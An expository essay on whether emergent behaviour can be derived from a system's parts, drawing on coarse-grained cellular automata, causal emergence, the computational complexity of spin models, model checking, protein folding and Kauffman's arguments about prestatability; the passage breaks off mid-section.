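*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from Wilson and others that weak emergence describes only our knowledge, because it is defined by what people can derive. Bedau's gun is a reasonable answer, since the regularity would exist whether or not anyone noticed it. Even so, someone could discover the regularity by simulating many starting patterns. The higher-level explanation adds information that a single simulation leaves out, but the parts and their rule determine all of that information.

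### What "in principle" means

Bedau and those who argue for strong emergence from large numbers of states agree that many systems have no useful shortcut that avoids simulation. They disagree about whether a property is still derivable in principle when the simulation is too large to run. Bedau holds that it is derivable if a simulation would produce it, however fast or slow the available computers are. Davies argues that a calculation needing more than the universe's 10^120 operations is impossible in principle, and that a supercalculator that could do it is a fiction.

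The disagreement matters less for things that actually happen. Bedau remarks that natural systems "simulate" themselves, in a trivial sense, by going through their own steps. A cell or a flock has therefore never needed more steps than the universe could provide. If Lloyd is right about what quantum computers can simulate, a derivation of what the system does also fits within the limit, although it may be finished no sooner than the event. The two meanings give different answers mainly for questions about a huge number of cases that never occur, such as how many of the 2^400 patterns on a small board would die out.

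## The view that higher levels have simpler laws of their own

Many large systems follow laws that refer only to large-scale quantities, so nobody has to simulate their parts. Each of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) points out. Yet an engineer can use the office's temperature and a few facts about its walls to estimate how fast it will cool. On this view, adding parts often makes the higher level easier to describe, which is nearly the opposite of what Fromm and Davies argue.

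### More is different

In "More is Different", Anderson accepted that the same basic laws govern all matter, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the rest of science from them, because each level needs new concepts. Much of his case rested on broken symmetry. The laws that govern atoms are the same at every place and in every direction, and a fluid is too, on average. When the fluid freezes, its atoms settle into rows at definite positions and angles, so the crystal has less symmetry than the laws that govern its atoms. Many of a crystal's properties, including its stiffness, depend on this lower symmetry.

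Some of the best evidence for simple large-scale laws comes from phase transitions. A liquid and its vapour become more alike as they approach the critical temperature, T_c, above which they are no longer distinct. Close to T_c, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, where β is about 0.33. A magnet whose spins can point only up or down loses its magnetisation according to the same formula, with the same β. Each time the temperature gets ten times closer to T_c, both quantities fall by slightly more than half.

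Physicists call this universality. Kenneth Wilson explained it in the early 1970s with the renormalisation group, which builds on an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. The physicist divides the spins into blocks, replaces each block with a single spin, works out how the new spins interact, and repeats the process. Most details of the original interactions matter less after each round, while a few, such as the distance from the critical temperature, matter more. Materials that differ only in the details that matter less therefore end up with the same description. The shared law doesn't supply T_c, which still depends on those details and varies widely between substances.

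### Simplifying the 256 elementary automata

In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried a similar method on systems that are supposed to have no shortcuts. They used the elementary cellular automata, the single-row kind with two states per cell. A cell and its two neighbours can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the next state for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 such rules, including Rule 110. The procedure has four steps:

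1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Run the rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, and record what the middle block becomes.
3. Choose a projection, which assigns each possible block to a coarse state, such as 0 or 1.
4. Check whether the coarse states of the three blocks always determine the coarse state of the middle block N steps later. If they do, the coarse states follow a rule of their own. If they don't, try another projection or another block size.

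This is an exact version of Carroll and Parola's test for an emergent theory.

Rule 146 is an example. A cell is live at the next step if it and both its neighbours are live, or if exactly one neighbour is live and the cell itself is dead. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three cells and counted a block as live only if all three cells were live. The blocks then follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays live only if both its neighbours are live too.

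The reason is that three live cells in a row can come only from five in a row. A long run of live cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, whatever surrounds it, and a run of 1,001 shrinks to three after 499 steps. The coarse rule captures this shrinking but leaves out all the random-looking patterns. A small change to those patterns can spread without limit yet never change the coarse state of any block.

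Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser version of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules you get from them by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. They didn't know whether these 16 were really different or whether the search had run out of computing power. In their map of simplifications from one elementary rule to another, a simple-looking rule never led to a complex-looking one.

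The result for Rule 110 is less impressive than one would expect from the total. It was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be a universal computer, and they took universality as proof of irreducibility. No row of cells produces the pattern 01010 under this rule, so it can appear only at the start. If that block counts as 1 and every other block of five counts as 0, the coarse row is all zeros after the start. They conceded that this made Rule 110 predictable only in a trivial way. They also found coarser versions that keep more information, but these discard only details that don't affect the long-run behaviour, so they are as complex as the original.

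Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), has more useful examples. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Grouping the road into pairs of spaces and counting the cars in each pair gives a three-state rule that distinguishes empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams. The paper also describes a universal automaton with 14 states per cell. It has a four-state coarse version in which nothing ever changes, because this version includes only the structures that persist and not what moves between them.

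Israeli and Goldenfeld also explained why simplification works so often. With blocks of two cells, they could simplify about a third of the 256 rules. Such a block has four possible states, but they could simplify random four-state automata only about once in 16 million attempts. Blocks do better because their behaviour is far from random. With blocks of four, the complete table of what each block becomes takes up 16,384 bits, but all of it can be generated from the eight bits of the original rule. The tables for larger blocks are even more repetitive, although those blocks have more states.

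They argued from this that almost every cellular automaton has a simpler description at a large enough scale. They had numerical evidence but no proof. Some of the effect is of the trivial kind, since larger blocks are more likely to include a pattern that never reappears. However, they got a similar result when they allowed only projections that assign equal numbers of states to 0 and 1.

### When the detailed state adds nothing

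Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give a general test for whether a level is self-contained. Imagine two people forecasting the same coarse quantity. One knows only its past values, and the other knows the complete detailed history of the system. If the second can never make a better forecast, the level is self-contained. In symbols, if X is the detailed state and Z the coarse one, the condition is

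I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is the information that one gives about the other, in bits. Rosas and colleagues compare such a level to software, because what a program does with its variables doesn't depend on the details of the transistors. They prove that, if X covers everything relevant, someone who can set the coarse state has as much control over its future as someone who can set every detail.

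If the system's next state depends only on its present one, the condition is met when any two detailed states in the same class have the same probability of moving to each of the other classes. Take a gas of 400 molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, someone picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/400 and rises by one with probability q(400 − z)/400. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in the first chamber, so knowing which of the 2.6 × 10^120 detailed states the gas is in predicts the next value of z no better than knowing which of its 401 possible values z has now.

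The parity of Rule 150 on a ring, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even, is another self-contained quantity. A cell's next state is 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among itself and its two neighbours. Each cell therefore counts three times towards the next total, and because three is odd, the parity never changes. This is about the simplest law possible, even though, as in Bar-Yam's example, finding the parity requires looking at every cell.

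Rosas and colleagues also say that the energy of an Ising model is self-contained. Their derivation assumes that swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged, which isn't generally true when only neighbours interact. On a ring of six such spins, 000001 and 000111 have the same energy, because each has two places where neighbours differ. Flipping the last spin of 000001 lowers the energy, but no single flip lowers the energy of 000111. Here, someone who knows the arrangement can forecast the energy better than someone who knows only its current value.

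When a level passes the test, simulating it can take much less work. Rosas and colleagues cite a model of refugees moving between camps that, under certain conditions, only needs to track the number of people at each location. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of locations and hardly at all on the number of people. Something similar might work for populations of AI agents, if anyone can find suitable variables. However, passing the test doesn't make a level interesting. Pure noise also passes, because nothing helps to predict it.

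### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel of Tufts University makes a stronger claim, that a coarse description can capture causes better than a detailed one. In Hoel (2025), *Causal Emergence 2.0*, he gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The room's temperature is a better account of what caused the reading than the exact positions of all the particles in the room, because many other arrangements of the particles would have produced the same reading, but a different temperature would not have.

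He and his co-authors introduced the theory in 2013, with a measure called effective information. This is how many bits of information a system's state gives about its state one step later, when the system is started in each of its possible states equally often. A system shows causal emergence if a coarse description of it has more effective information than the detailed one.

In a system with four states, suppose A, B and C each lead to A, B or C with equal probability, and D always leads to D. If someone starts the system in each state equally often, it also ends up in each state equally often, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing the starting state leaves log2(3) ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty three-quarters of the time and none for D, or 1.189 bits on average. The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. If we treat A, B and C as a single state,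 X, then X always leads to X and D always leads to D, so the effective information is 1 bit, a gain of 0.189 bits.

Critics objected to the assumption that each state is set equally often. In this example, setting the four detailed states equally often puts the system in X three-quarters of the time, but setting the two coarse states equally often puts it there only half the time. If the coarse calculation uses weights of three-quarters and one-quarter instead, the effective information is 0.811 bits, the same as at the detailed level, so the whole gain came from changing the weights.

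Hoel instead complains that the measure misses some cases. Suppose states A and B each lead at random to A or B, and states C and D each lead at random to C or D. Combining each pair into one state removes all the randomness, but the effective information stays at 1 bit. Hoel gives an eight-state version of this example and thinks it should count as causal emergence.

His new measure is based on two probabilities, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of an effect given its cause, and necessity is one minus the probability of the effect without that cause. A version in bits equals the effective information divided by log2(n) for a system with n states. It reaches its maximum of 1 when each state leads with certainty to a different state.

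| System | Effective information, detailed | Effective information, coarse | New score, detailed | New score, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C mix; D stays | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| A and B mix; C and D mix | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The new score rises in both systems and is less sensitive to the weights. With weights of three-quarters and one-quarter, the coarse score for the first system is 0.81, still twice the detailed one. But both descriptions give the same 0.81 bits of information, and the score doubles only because the coarse state takes one bit to specify and the detailed state takes two. The version with plain probabilities also rises, partly because landing somewhere in X is easier to predict than landing on A. The new measure therefore reflects how reliable a description is for its size more than anything extra that the higher level does.

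Hoel's other main change is to follow a path from the most detailed description to a coarse one and credit each step with the increase it brings, rather than look for a single best scale. In the first system above, combining A and B raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and adding C raises it to 1. He then measures how evenly these increases are spread across the steps, which he calls emergent complexity. Here it is 0.87 bits, out of a maximum of 1 for two steps. In his pair of eight-state examples, it is 1.67 bits for a system with little structure between its finest and coarsest scales, and 2.07 bits for one with more. These results depend on the path chosen. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extended the analysis to the system's full multiscale structure. They found that even simple systems have a hierarchy of scales that contribute, though these are only a small share of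 the possible ones.

The journal *Patterns* published the theory in January 2026 as Hoel's *Quantifying emergent complexity*. In *Now published*, a post about the preprint, Hoel admits that the mathematics of the original version had "holes and flaws". Researchers had already applied that version to real data. *Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a study of protein networks in more than 1,800 species. In that study, causal emergence was generally greater in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

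Neither version suggests that the higher level can't be derived from the lower one. The detailed system determines every number in the table above, and Hoel says that causal emergence can occur even when the higher level is fully reducible. He also accepts that causal emergence disappears if every detailed state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. A closed system that followed Newton's laws exactly would behave this way. Hoel says that scientists' models almost never do, because they contain noise or leave something out.

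### Can anyone find the variables from below?

The physicist George Ellis thinks that higher-level laws do support strong emergence, even in ordinary solids. In Ellis (2020), *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, he adopts Chalmers's definition but applies it to the variables in which a law is written. The emergence is weak if someone can find these variables from the lower level alone, using a general procedure such as averaging, and strong if they need concepts from what they already know about the higher level.

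Ellis's evidence comes from how physicists work. He quotes Anthony Leggett, who wrote in 1992 that nobody had come close to deriving Ohm's law from microscopic principles without many extra assumptions. Leggett thought physicists would hardly have made these assumptions if they hadn't known the result they wanted. Ellis also cites Steven Weinberg's derivation of superconductivity, which works only if momenta are measured from the Fermi surface, the boundary between the momenta that electrons in a metal occupy and those they leave empty. According to Ellis, physicists can find the position of this surface only from the large-scale theory. He makes a similar argument about phonons, vibrations of a crystal that behave like particles and affect how its electrons move, because they exist only once the atoms have formed a crystal.

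The claim about the Fermi surface is too strong. For electrons that don't interact, the surface is a sphere of radius (3π²n)^(1/3), where n is the number of electrons per unit volume, and physicists routinely calculate more complicated surfaces from the arrangement of atoms in a metal. Ellis himself says that crystallisation is weakly emergent, because atoms settle into the arrangement with the least energy, so someone could also derive the crystal from the atoms and then the phonons from the crystal. Leggett's point about how physicists came up with their approximations is stronger, but it is about how people discover variables, not whether the lower level determines them.

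The experiments with cellular automata test Ellis's claim more directly. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't need to know the large-scale behaviour of Rule 146 to find its coarse variable. They tried every way of assigning blocks of up to four cells to 0 or 1. This general procedure uses only the lower-level rule, so the emergence is weak by Ellis's definition. The examples in *Software in the natural world* are less help here because they mostly start with variables physicists already knew, such as the number of molecules in a chamber.

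The number of states is a serious obstacle to finding a simple higher-level description by trying every possibility, even when the description is easy to use once found. There are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways of assigning blocks of N cells to 0 or 1, excluding the two that give every block the same value. That is 14 for blocks of two, 65,534 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. The general problem of grouping states is no easier. Four spins have only 16 states, but there are more than ten billion ways to divide those states into classes.

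Better methods can reduce the computation needed. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, build up each projection one block at a time and abandon it as soon as it leads to a contradiction. For blocks of four cells, this took about 80 million comparisons instead of 17 billion, and each extra cell multiplied the work by roughly ten. They completed the search for blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop and found 56 new simplifications from one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six. The order of the search also matters, and for one pair of rules a lucky starting point cut the number of comparisons from 241,000 to 60.

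Song and Grochow still couldn't simplify 20 rules, including the original 16. Nobody knew how to prove that such a rule has no coarser version at any block size. Song and Grochow also left open whether some brute-force search is unavoidable.

Checking every possible coarse description with Hoel's measure also leads to a combinatorial explosion. He and others have found shortcuts that estimate the possible gain without checking them all. The detailed description's score alone sets an upper limit on the gain, since no description can score more than 1, but it doesn't show which coarse description would achieve it. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* tries to learn the variables from observations, and says that most conventional methods either need someone to define the variables in advance or suit only particular engineered systems.

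An exhaustive search also tends to find several coarse descriptions of the same system. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that the system determines which descriptions are valid, but people choose among them according to what they want to know. For example, the all-zero version of Rule 110 is valid, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the rule is computing.

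## Does the number of possible states measure how hard prediction is?

Davies and Fromm argue that nobody can derive a system's behaviour from its parts if the system has more possible states than the roughly 10^120 operations the universe could have performed. That follows only if a derivation has to go through the states one at a time, or at least takes work that grows in proportion to their number, and many problems can be solved with less work than that.

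*Computational Complexity for Physicists* (Mertens, 2002) recounts how Leonhard Euler studied in 1736 whether people in Königsberg could cross each of the town's seven bridges exactly once and return home. Listing every route would answer the question, but Euler saw that with many more bridges this method "could not be used at all". He proved that such a walk exists in a connected town if and only if every piece of land has an even number of bridges. With 400 bridges, checking this takes a few hundred additions.

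Mertens also compares three problems that look alike: connecting a set of offices by the cheapest network of phone lines, assigning workers to tasks at the lowest total cost, and finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

| Problem, with 100 offices, workers or cities | Possible answers | Fast method known? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest network | 10^196 | Yes |
| Cheapest assignment | About 10^158 | Yes |
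| Shortest round trip | About 10^156 | No |

The round trip is the hardest of these problems, although it has the fewest possible answers. The network is easy because someone can start from one office and keep adding the cheapest line to an office not yet connected, and none of these choices ever has to be undone. In a round trip, choosing a short link now can force a long one later, and nobody knows a rule that avoids this. This comparison applies to the worst cases, and Mertens notes that typical cases are often much easier. By 2006, David Applegate and colleagues had found a round trip through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists.

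### The same number of spins in different arrangements

A flat grid of 21 by 21 spins has 2^441 states, or about 6 × 10^132, which is well over Davies's limit. A laptop can still compute the grid's partition function exactly, even though the function is a sum over all these states, in which a state with energy E contributes e^(−E/T) at temperature T.

One way is to go through the grid spin by spin and keep a running total for each arrangement of the latest 21 spins. Earlier spins affect later ones only through those 21, so nothing else about them matters. There are 2^21, or about two million, such arrangements, and the whole calculation takes roughly a billion updates. The amount of work depends on how the spins are connected:

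| Arrangement of 441 spins | Running totals needed |
|---|---|
| A single row | 2 |
| A flat grid, 21 by 21 | About 2 million |
| A solid block, 7 by 7 by 9 | About 6 × 10^14 |
| Every pair interacts, all with the same strength | At most 442 |
| Every pair interacts, each with its own strength | Up to about 3 × 10^132 |

All five systems have the same number of states. In the fourth, symmetry makes the problem easy because the energy depends only on how many spins are up.

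This method becomes useless for large grids, since a flat 100 by 100 grid would need 2^100 totals. A much better method exists when there is no external field. The energy of a state then depends only on which neighbours disagree, and lines drawn between disagreeing neighbours form the borders of islands of up or down spins. In the 1960s, Pieter Kasteleyn and Michael Fisher turned the sum over all patterns of borders into a calculation closely related to a determinant. A determinant with 441 rows has 441! terms, but eliminating one row after another evaluates it in about 441³, or 86 million, steps. Because most entries are zero, *Learning Planar Ising Models* (2015) puts the work for n spins at about n^(3/2), which is 9,261 for 441 spins, times a constant.

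The elimination relies on some terms having minus signs. If every term has a plus sign, the sum is called a permanent. It has the same number of terms, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check.

A small change to the grid can remove the shortcut. According to *Planar Graphical Models which are Easy* (2009), even a uniform magnetic field makes the planar problem as hard as those counting problems. The energy then depends on the number of spins inside each border as well as on the border's length. Crossing links also make the problem harder. If the links can be drawn without crossing on a surface with g handles (a doughnut has one), the work grows by a factor of 4^g, according to *Tractable Minor-free Generalization of Planar Zero-field Ising Models* (2019). For a solid block, g grows in proportion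 to the number of spins.

Finding the state with the lowest energy shows the same divide. Suppose some interactions have lower energy when two neighbours agree, and others when they differ. A square with an odd number of the second kind cannot satisfy all four of its interactions. On a flat grid without a field, the unsatisfied interactions form chains that join such squares in pairs, so the task is to find the pairing that adds the least energy, which is closely related to the assignment problem. In three dimensions the chains become surfaces, and nobody knows a fast method. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that the problem is NP-hard even for a grid only two layers thick, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Conflict between interactions is therefore not enough to make the problem hard, since the flat grid has it too and can be solved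 quickly.

### Circuits with more than 10^120 states

Engineers meet very large numbers of states when they check designs for computer chips. A model checker is a program that determines whether a design meets a specification in every state it can reach. The specification might require, for example, that two devices never write to the same memory at once. Early model checkers listed the states, and Edmund Clarke recalls in a history of the field that the one he built in the early 1980s could handle between 10^4 and 10^5. In 1987 his student Ken McMillan realised that a checker could work with whole sets of states instead. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis say in *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, that this made it possible to verify examples with more than 10^20 states, and that later refinements raised the number to more than 10^120.

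The method stores each set as a binary decision diagram. You check whether a state belongs to the set by starting at the top and following the branch that matches one bit's value, 0 or 1, at each decision point until you reach "yes" or "no". A full tree for 400 bits would have 2^400 endings, but Clarke and Lerda (2007) explain in *Model Checking* that the diagram merges branches that continue identically and omits any bit that makes no difference.

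The decision diagram for Bar-Yam's parity rule represents all 2^399 states with an odd total using only 799 decision points. After the first 200 bits, all that matters is whether their total is odd or even, so 2^200 paths lead to just two decision points.

The size of a decision diagram can depend enormously on the order in which it tests the bits. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, use the example "a and b are both 1, or c and d are both 1". With 200 such pairs instead of two, a diagram that tests the two bits of each pair consecutively has 400 decision points. A diagram that tests the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits has about 3 × 10^60, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of first bits.

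To check a design, the program begins with the diagram for the starting states and adds every state the design can reach in one step. It repeats this until the diagram stops changing, then checks whether the diagram includes any forbidden state. This simple version would be impractical for a 400-bit counter, because each round would add only one new state. Burch and colleagues describe a remedy in which the program combines two steps into one, then two of those into one, and so on, so that 400 doublings cover 2^400 steps.

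Clarke attributes the success of decision diagrams to regularity in circuits and protocols, but some circuits lack the kind of regularity that keeps the diagrams small. For the middle digit of the product of two n-bit numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with n, whatever the order of the variables. Abstraction can help in such cases. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) group data values into classes, for example by their remainders when divided by a small number. The remainders on division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 together identify every number below 110,880, so multiplication can be checked one remainder at a time. Using several kinds of abstraction, they verified a 16-bit multiplier and an arithmetic circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states.

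Other methods search for a solution to a large logical formula. In an example from the Turing lecture, a circuit had 9,510 one-bit memory cells, enough for 2^9510 or about 10^2863 states, and a program found its shortest error, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. Such a search can find errors but doesn't by itself prove that there are none. To prove that, many recent tools use an algorithm called IC3, including the tool in Su, Yang and colleagues' *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025). IC3 looks for a set of states that the circuit can't leave and that includes the starting states but none of the forbidden ones.

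These results show that a huge number of states doesn't by itself make derivation impossible, but they don't show that cells or societies are easy to predict. Engineers build circuits from repeated parts and can redesign one that is too hard to check. Clarke and colleagues say that software has been harder to verify because it is less regular. They add that in the worst case the state explosion is unavoidable unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

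### How proteins fold

Davies's own example, proteins, is a better test because nobody designed them to be easy to predict. With Davies's five orientations for each amino acid, a chain of 100 has 5^100, or about 8 × 10^69, possible shapes. Trying them all at 10^13 shapes a second would take more than 10^49 years, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second. This is called Levinthal's paradox, after the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal, who did a similar calculation in the late 1960s and concluded that proteins don't search at random.

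In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi showed that a small bias is enough to resolve Levinthal's paradox. If each amino acid is equally likely to be in any of five orientations, the chance that all 100 are in the right one at a given moment is 1 in 8 × 10^69. If the right orientation instead has lower energy than each of the others by three times the thermal energy, each amino acid is right about five-sixths of the time. The number of possible shapes is the same, but the chance that all 100 are right at once rises to about 1 in 80 million. At Levinthal's rate, a protein would try 80 million shapes in a few millionths of a second.

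Peter Wolynes, José Onuchic and others describe the energies of a protein's shapes as a funnel, in which most changes that lower the energy also bring the chain closer to its final form. A random chain is more like the three-dimensional spins with conflicting interactions. The attractions between its parts compete, and it can get stuck in many unrelated shapes with nearly the same energy. Joseph Bryngelson and Wolynes proposed in 1987 that evolution selected chains with unusually little conflict between these attractions. This would answer Davies's open question of whether chains in general fold quickly or only those that evolution selected. The proposal is also consistent with the result that finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, even in very simplified models.

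In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated the atoms of 12 small proteins and the surrounding water, using the same force equations for all of them. The simulated proteins repeatedly folded into the structures known from experiments. Two of the proteins had more than 60 amino acids, Davies's lower threshold. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman and colleagues had designed a protein with a fold not known in nature, and X-ray measurements closely matched the design. That protein had 93 amino acids, one more than Davies's upper threshold.

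Machine learning made it possible to predict protein structures on a large scale. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 measured structures. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, because positions that mutate together are often in contact. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. In the 2024 round of the test, assessors described predicting the fold of a single protein domain as nearly solved.

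Predicting how proteins move was harder. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues tested AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two folds. Among seven that were not in its training data, it found both folds for only one. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the sites where small molecules bind to proteins so that binding should have been impossible. Several models, including AlphaFold 3, often still placed the molecule there. Other models deal with motion directly. One is BioEmu, which Sarah Lewis and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025. It was trained partly on simulations and generates the range of shapes that a protein takes.

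Davies's claim was about how well a protein works as an enzyme, which is harder to predict than its shape, but there has been progress on this too. In 2025 Anna Lauko and colleagues designed enzymes that break a particular kind of chemical bond, some with folds unlike those of natural enzymes that do the same job. They had to make and test only small batches to find working ones, although there are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids.

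An emergentist can reply that AlphaFold learned from whole proteins, which fits Broad's suggestion, quoted by Davies, that the only way to discover the laws of living bodies may be "to study living bodies as such". The reply is fair, because AlphaFold's success shows that a pattern connects sequence to structure, but not that anyone could have found the pattern by studying amino acids alone. The simulations are better evidence against Broad, because their force equations come mostly from quantum calculations and measurements on small molecules, although researchers have adjusted some of the equations to match the behaviour of short protein chains.

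The reply doesn't help Davies, however. He argued that the number of combinations puts a protein's behaviour beyond calculation, but a network trained on fewer than 10^6 structures can calculate the shapes of proteins that weren't in its training data. If a law of proteins had to be learned from whole proteins, that would be because it couldn't be worked out from their parts, and the number of possible proteins would have little to do with it.

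### Four hundred entangled particles

Davies's prediction about quantum computers avoids many of these problems. A general state of n two-state particles, or qubits, has 2^n coefficients. In *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity, Quantum Information*, Davies uses this and a bound of 10^122 bits to derive a limit of about 400 entangled qubits. Asked what would go wrong with 500, he suggested there might be extra errors, ultimately of cosmological origin, that no error correction could remove.

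Fully describing the probabilities for 400 ordinary coins, which may be correlated in any way, also takes 2^400 numbers. By this reasoning, a classical computer that uses random bits should fail once it uses about 400 of them, which nobody believes. Davies could answer that the coins really have one definite set of faces, and that the probabilities only reflect someone's ignorance of it. Quantum coefficients are harder to interpret this way because they can cancel each other. But that is a dispute about what a quantum state is, and counting the possible states doesn't settle it.

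Davies also recognised that counting coefficients is too crude, and he allows that states with short descriptions may escape the limit. The largest entangled states that experimenters have made have short descriptions. In 2017 Florian Fröwis and colleagues reported entanglement among at least 16 million atoms in a crystal, but the atoms shared a single absorbed photon, and that state takes only a few words to describe. In 2025 a team at IBM entangled 120 qubits in a state with only two nonzero coefficients. The same year, Dolev Bluvstein and colleagues ran error-correcting codes on arrays of up to 448 atoms, and such codes also use states with short descriptions.

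Experiments with random circuits come closer to the general states that Davies had in mind. By the end of 2025, teams at Google and in China had run these circuits on roughly 100 qubits, whose joint state has about 10^30 coefficients. Quantum mechanics had worked as expected so far, but 10^30 is far below 10^122.

Even larger experiments might not test the stricter version of Davies's limit, which applies to the length of a state's shortest description. A circuit of 500 qubits and 10,000 gates can be described in less than a million bits, and this description also specifies the state it produces. To make a state with no short description, an experimenter would need a circuit about as long as the list of the state's coefficients. Random errors might not push the state past the limit as soon as Davies expects. If each error can be described by where and when it occurred and what it did, a million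 errors would add perhaps a hundred million bits. The limit would then rule out only states that nobody could prepare, and a quantum computer with thousands of qubits could work normally.

### When a count does show difficulty

One counting argument proves something close to what Davies and Fromm want. In 1949 Claude Shannon compared the number of possible yes-or-no properties of N bits, which is 2^(2^N), with the number of circuits of a given size. There are far fewer small circuits than properties, so almost every property needs a circuit with about 2^N/N gates, which for 400 bits is about 6 × 10^117. If the higher-level properties of a system were a random selection from all possible ones, nobody could calculate them.

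But the properties people want to predict come from short rules that act between neighbours and are the same everywhere, which makes them a tiny and unusual minority. Applying Shannon's result to a cell would require showing that the cell's behaviour is as patternless as a typical property, and a count of its states can't show that. Short rules can still create hard problems, as they do for three-dimensional spins. There the difficulty comes from how much information about the other regions is needed to calculate each region's contribution, in the form of the running totals above, and from the lack of any known symmetry or algebraic trick that makes most of this information unnecessary. Nobody has proved that such a trick doesn't exist, because a proof would settle whether P = NP, a major open question in computer science.

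The difficulty also depends on the question. In a magnet of any shape where every interaction favours aligned spins and there is no external field, the lowest-energy states are easy to find, because they have all spins up or all spins down. Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair showed in 1993 that computing the partition function of such a magnet exactly is as hard as any counting problem, but they also gave a fast method for approximating it to any desired accuracy.

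## Can a finite system behave in a way that cannot be derived?

Undecidability requires something infinite, but a real cell or magnet has a finite number of parts. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out that anyone can settle a finite problem by checking every possibility. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions the objection that the spectral gap theorem is meaningless because an actual computer can solve any finite set of quantum spins. This overstates what actual computers can do, but a computer with unlimited time and memory could do it. Anyone who uses undecidability to support strong emergence in real things therefore has to explain how results about infinite models apply to finite systems.

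### The reply from Gu and colleagues

Gu and colleagues concede that most scientists would call the behaviour of any finite system with finite energy computable. But they argue that we wouldn't understand a complex system even if a supercomputer could simulate it. To understand it, physicists need concepts such as phase transitions and the renormalisation group, which Gu and colleagues say apply only to infinite systems.

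The partition function of a finite magnet is a sum of finitely many terms, each of which varies smoothly with temperature, so the total does too. A truly sudden phase transition therefore needs infinitely many spins. *Less is Different* (2011) says that most approaches to phase transitions take the infinite limit, although some physicists have found ways to do without it.

But our understanding a system is different from anyone being able to derive its behaviour. The reply also assumes that a large sample behaves like an infinite one. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) argues that the finite systems are the real ones, and that physicists should check whether their properties approach those of the infinite system as the finite systems grow.

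Undecidability means that this check has no general method. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for every grid, how big a sample must be for its magnetisation to be within 0.01 of the infinite grid's. Someone could then estimate the magnetisation of any infinite grid by computing that of a sample that size, which Gu and colleagues argue is impossible. Some grids must therefore need extraordinarily large samples to resemble the infinite version, and for those grids the infinite model is a poor guide to any real piece of material.

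### Variables that nobody could list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that some behavior cannot be derived, and his argument does not start from infinity. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) gives the example of seven billiard balls on a table. A physicist can state every possible arrangement and motion of the balls in advance, and Newton's laws then determine their path. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) argues that nobody can state the possibilities for living things in advance, because evolution keeps changing what is possible.

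One of Kauffman's favourite examples is the swim bladder, which helps a fish control its depth and probably evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Before swim bladders existed, no biologist could have known to include the amount of air in one as a variable. Once they existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside them. The swim bladder makes this possible without causing it, a relation that Kauffman and his co-authors call enablement.

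*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) makes the same argument about the uses of objects. Nobody can list all the uses of an object or deduce the new ones, so no law determines how the biosphere will evolve, and life is "based on physics but beyond physics".

An obvious reply is that the fish's atoms always had positions and velocities, so a physicist who could follow them would also be following the swim bladder, even without a name for it. Kauffman's claim is more plausible if it concerns only the higher-level variables that biologists use.

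Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, examines this version. He keeps the detailed states fixed and treats each higher-level variable as a way of grouping them. He then separates two questions:

- **Formal prestatability.** Can someone state in advance a vocabulary of variables from which every higher-level description the problem allows can be built?
- **Dynamical prestatability.** Given that vocabulary, can an algorithm tell, for each variable in it, whether the variable will ever matter? A variable matters if someone needs it to predict a chosen quantity over a fixed number of future steps.

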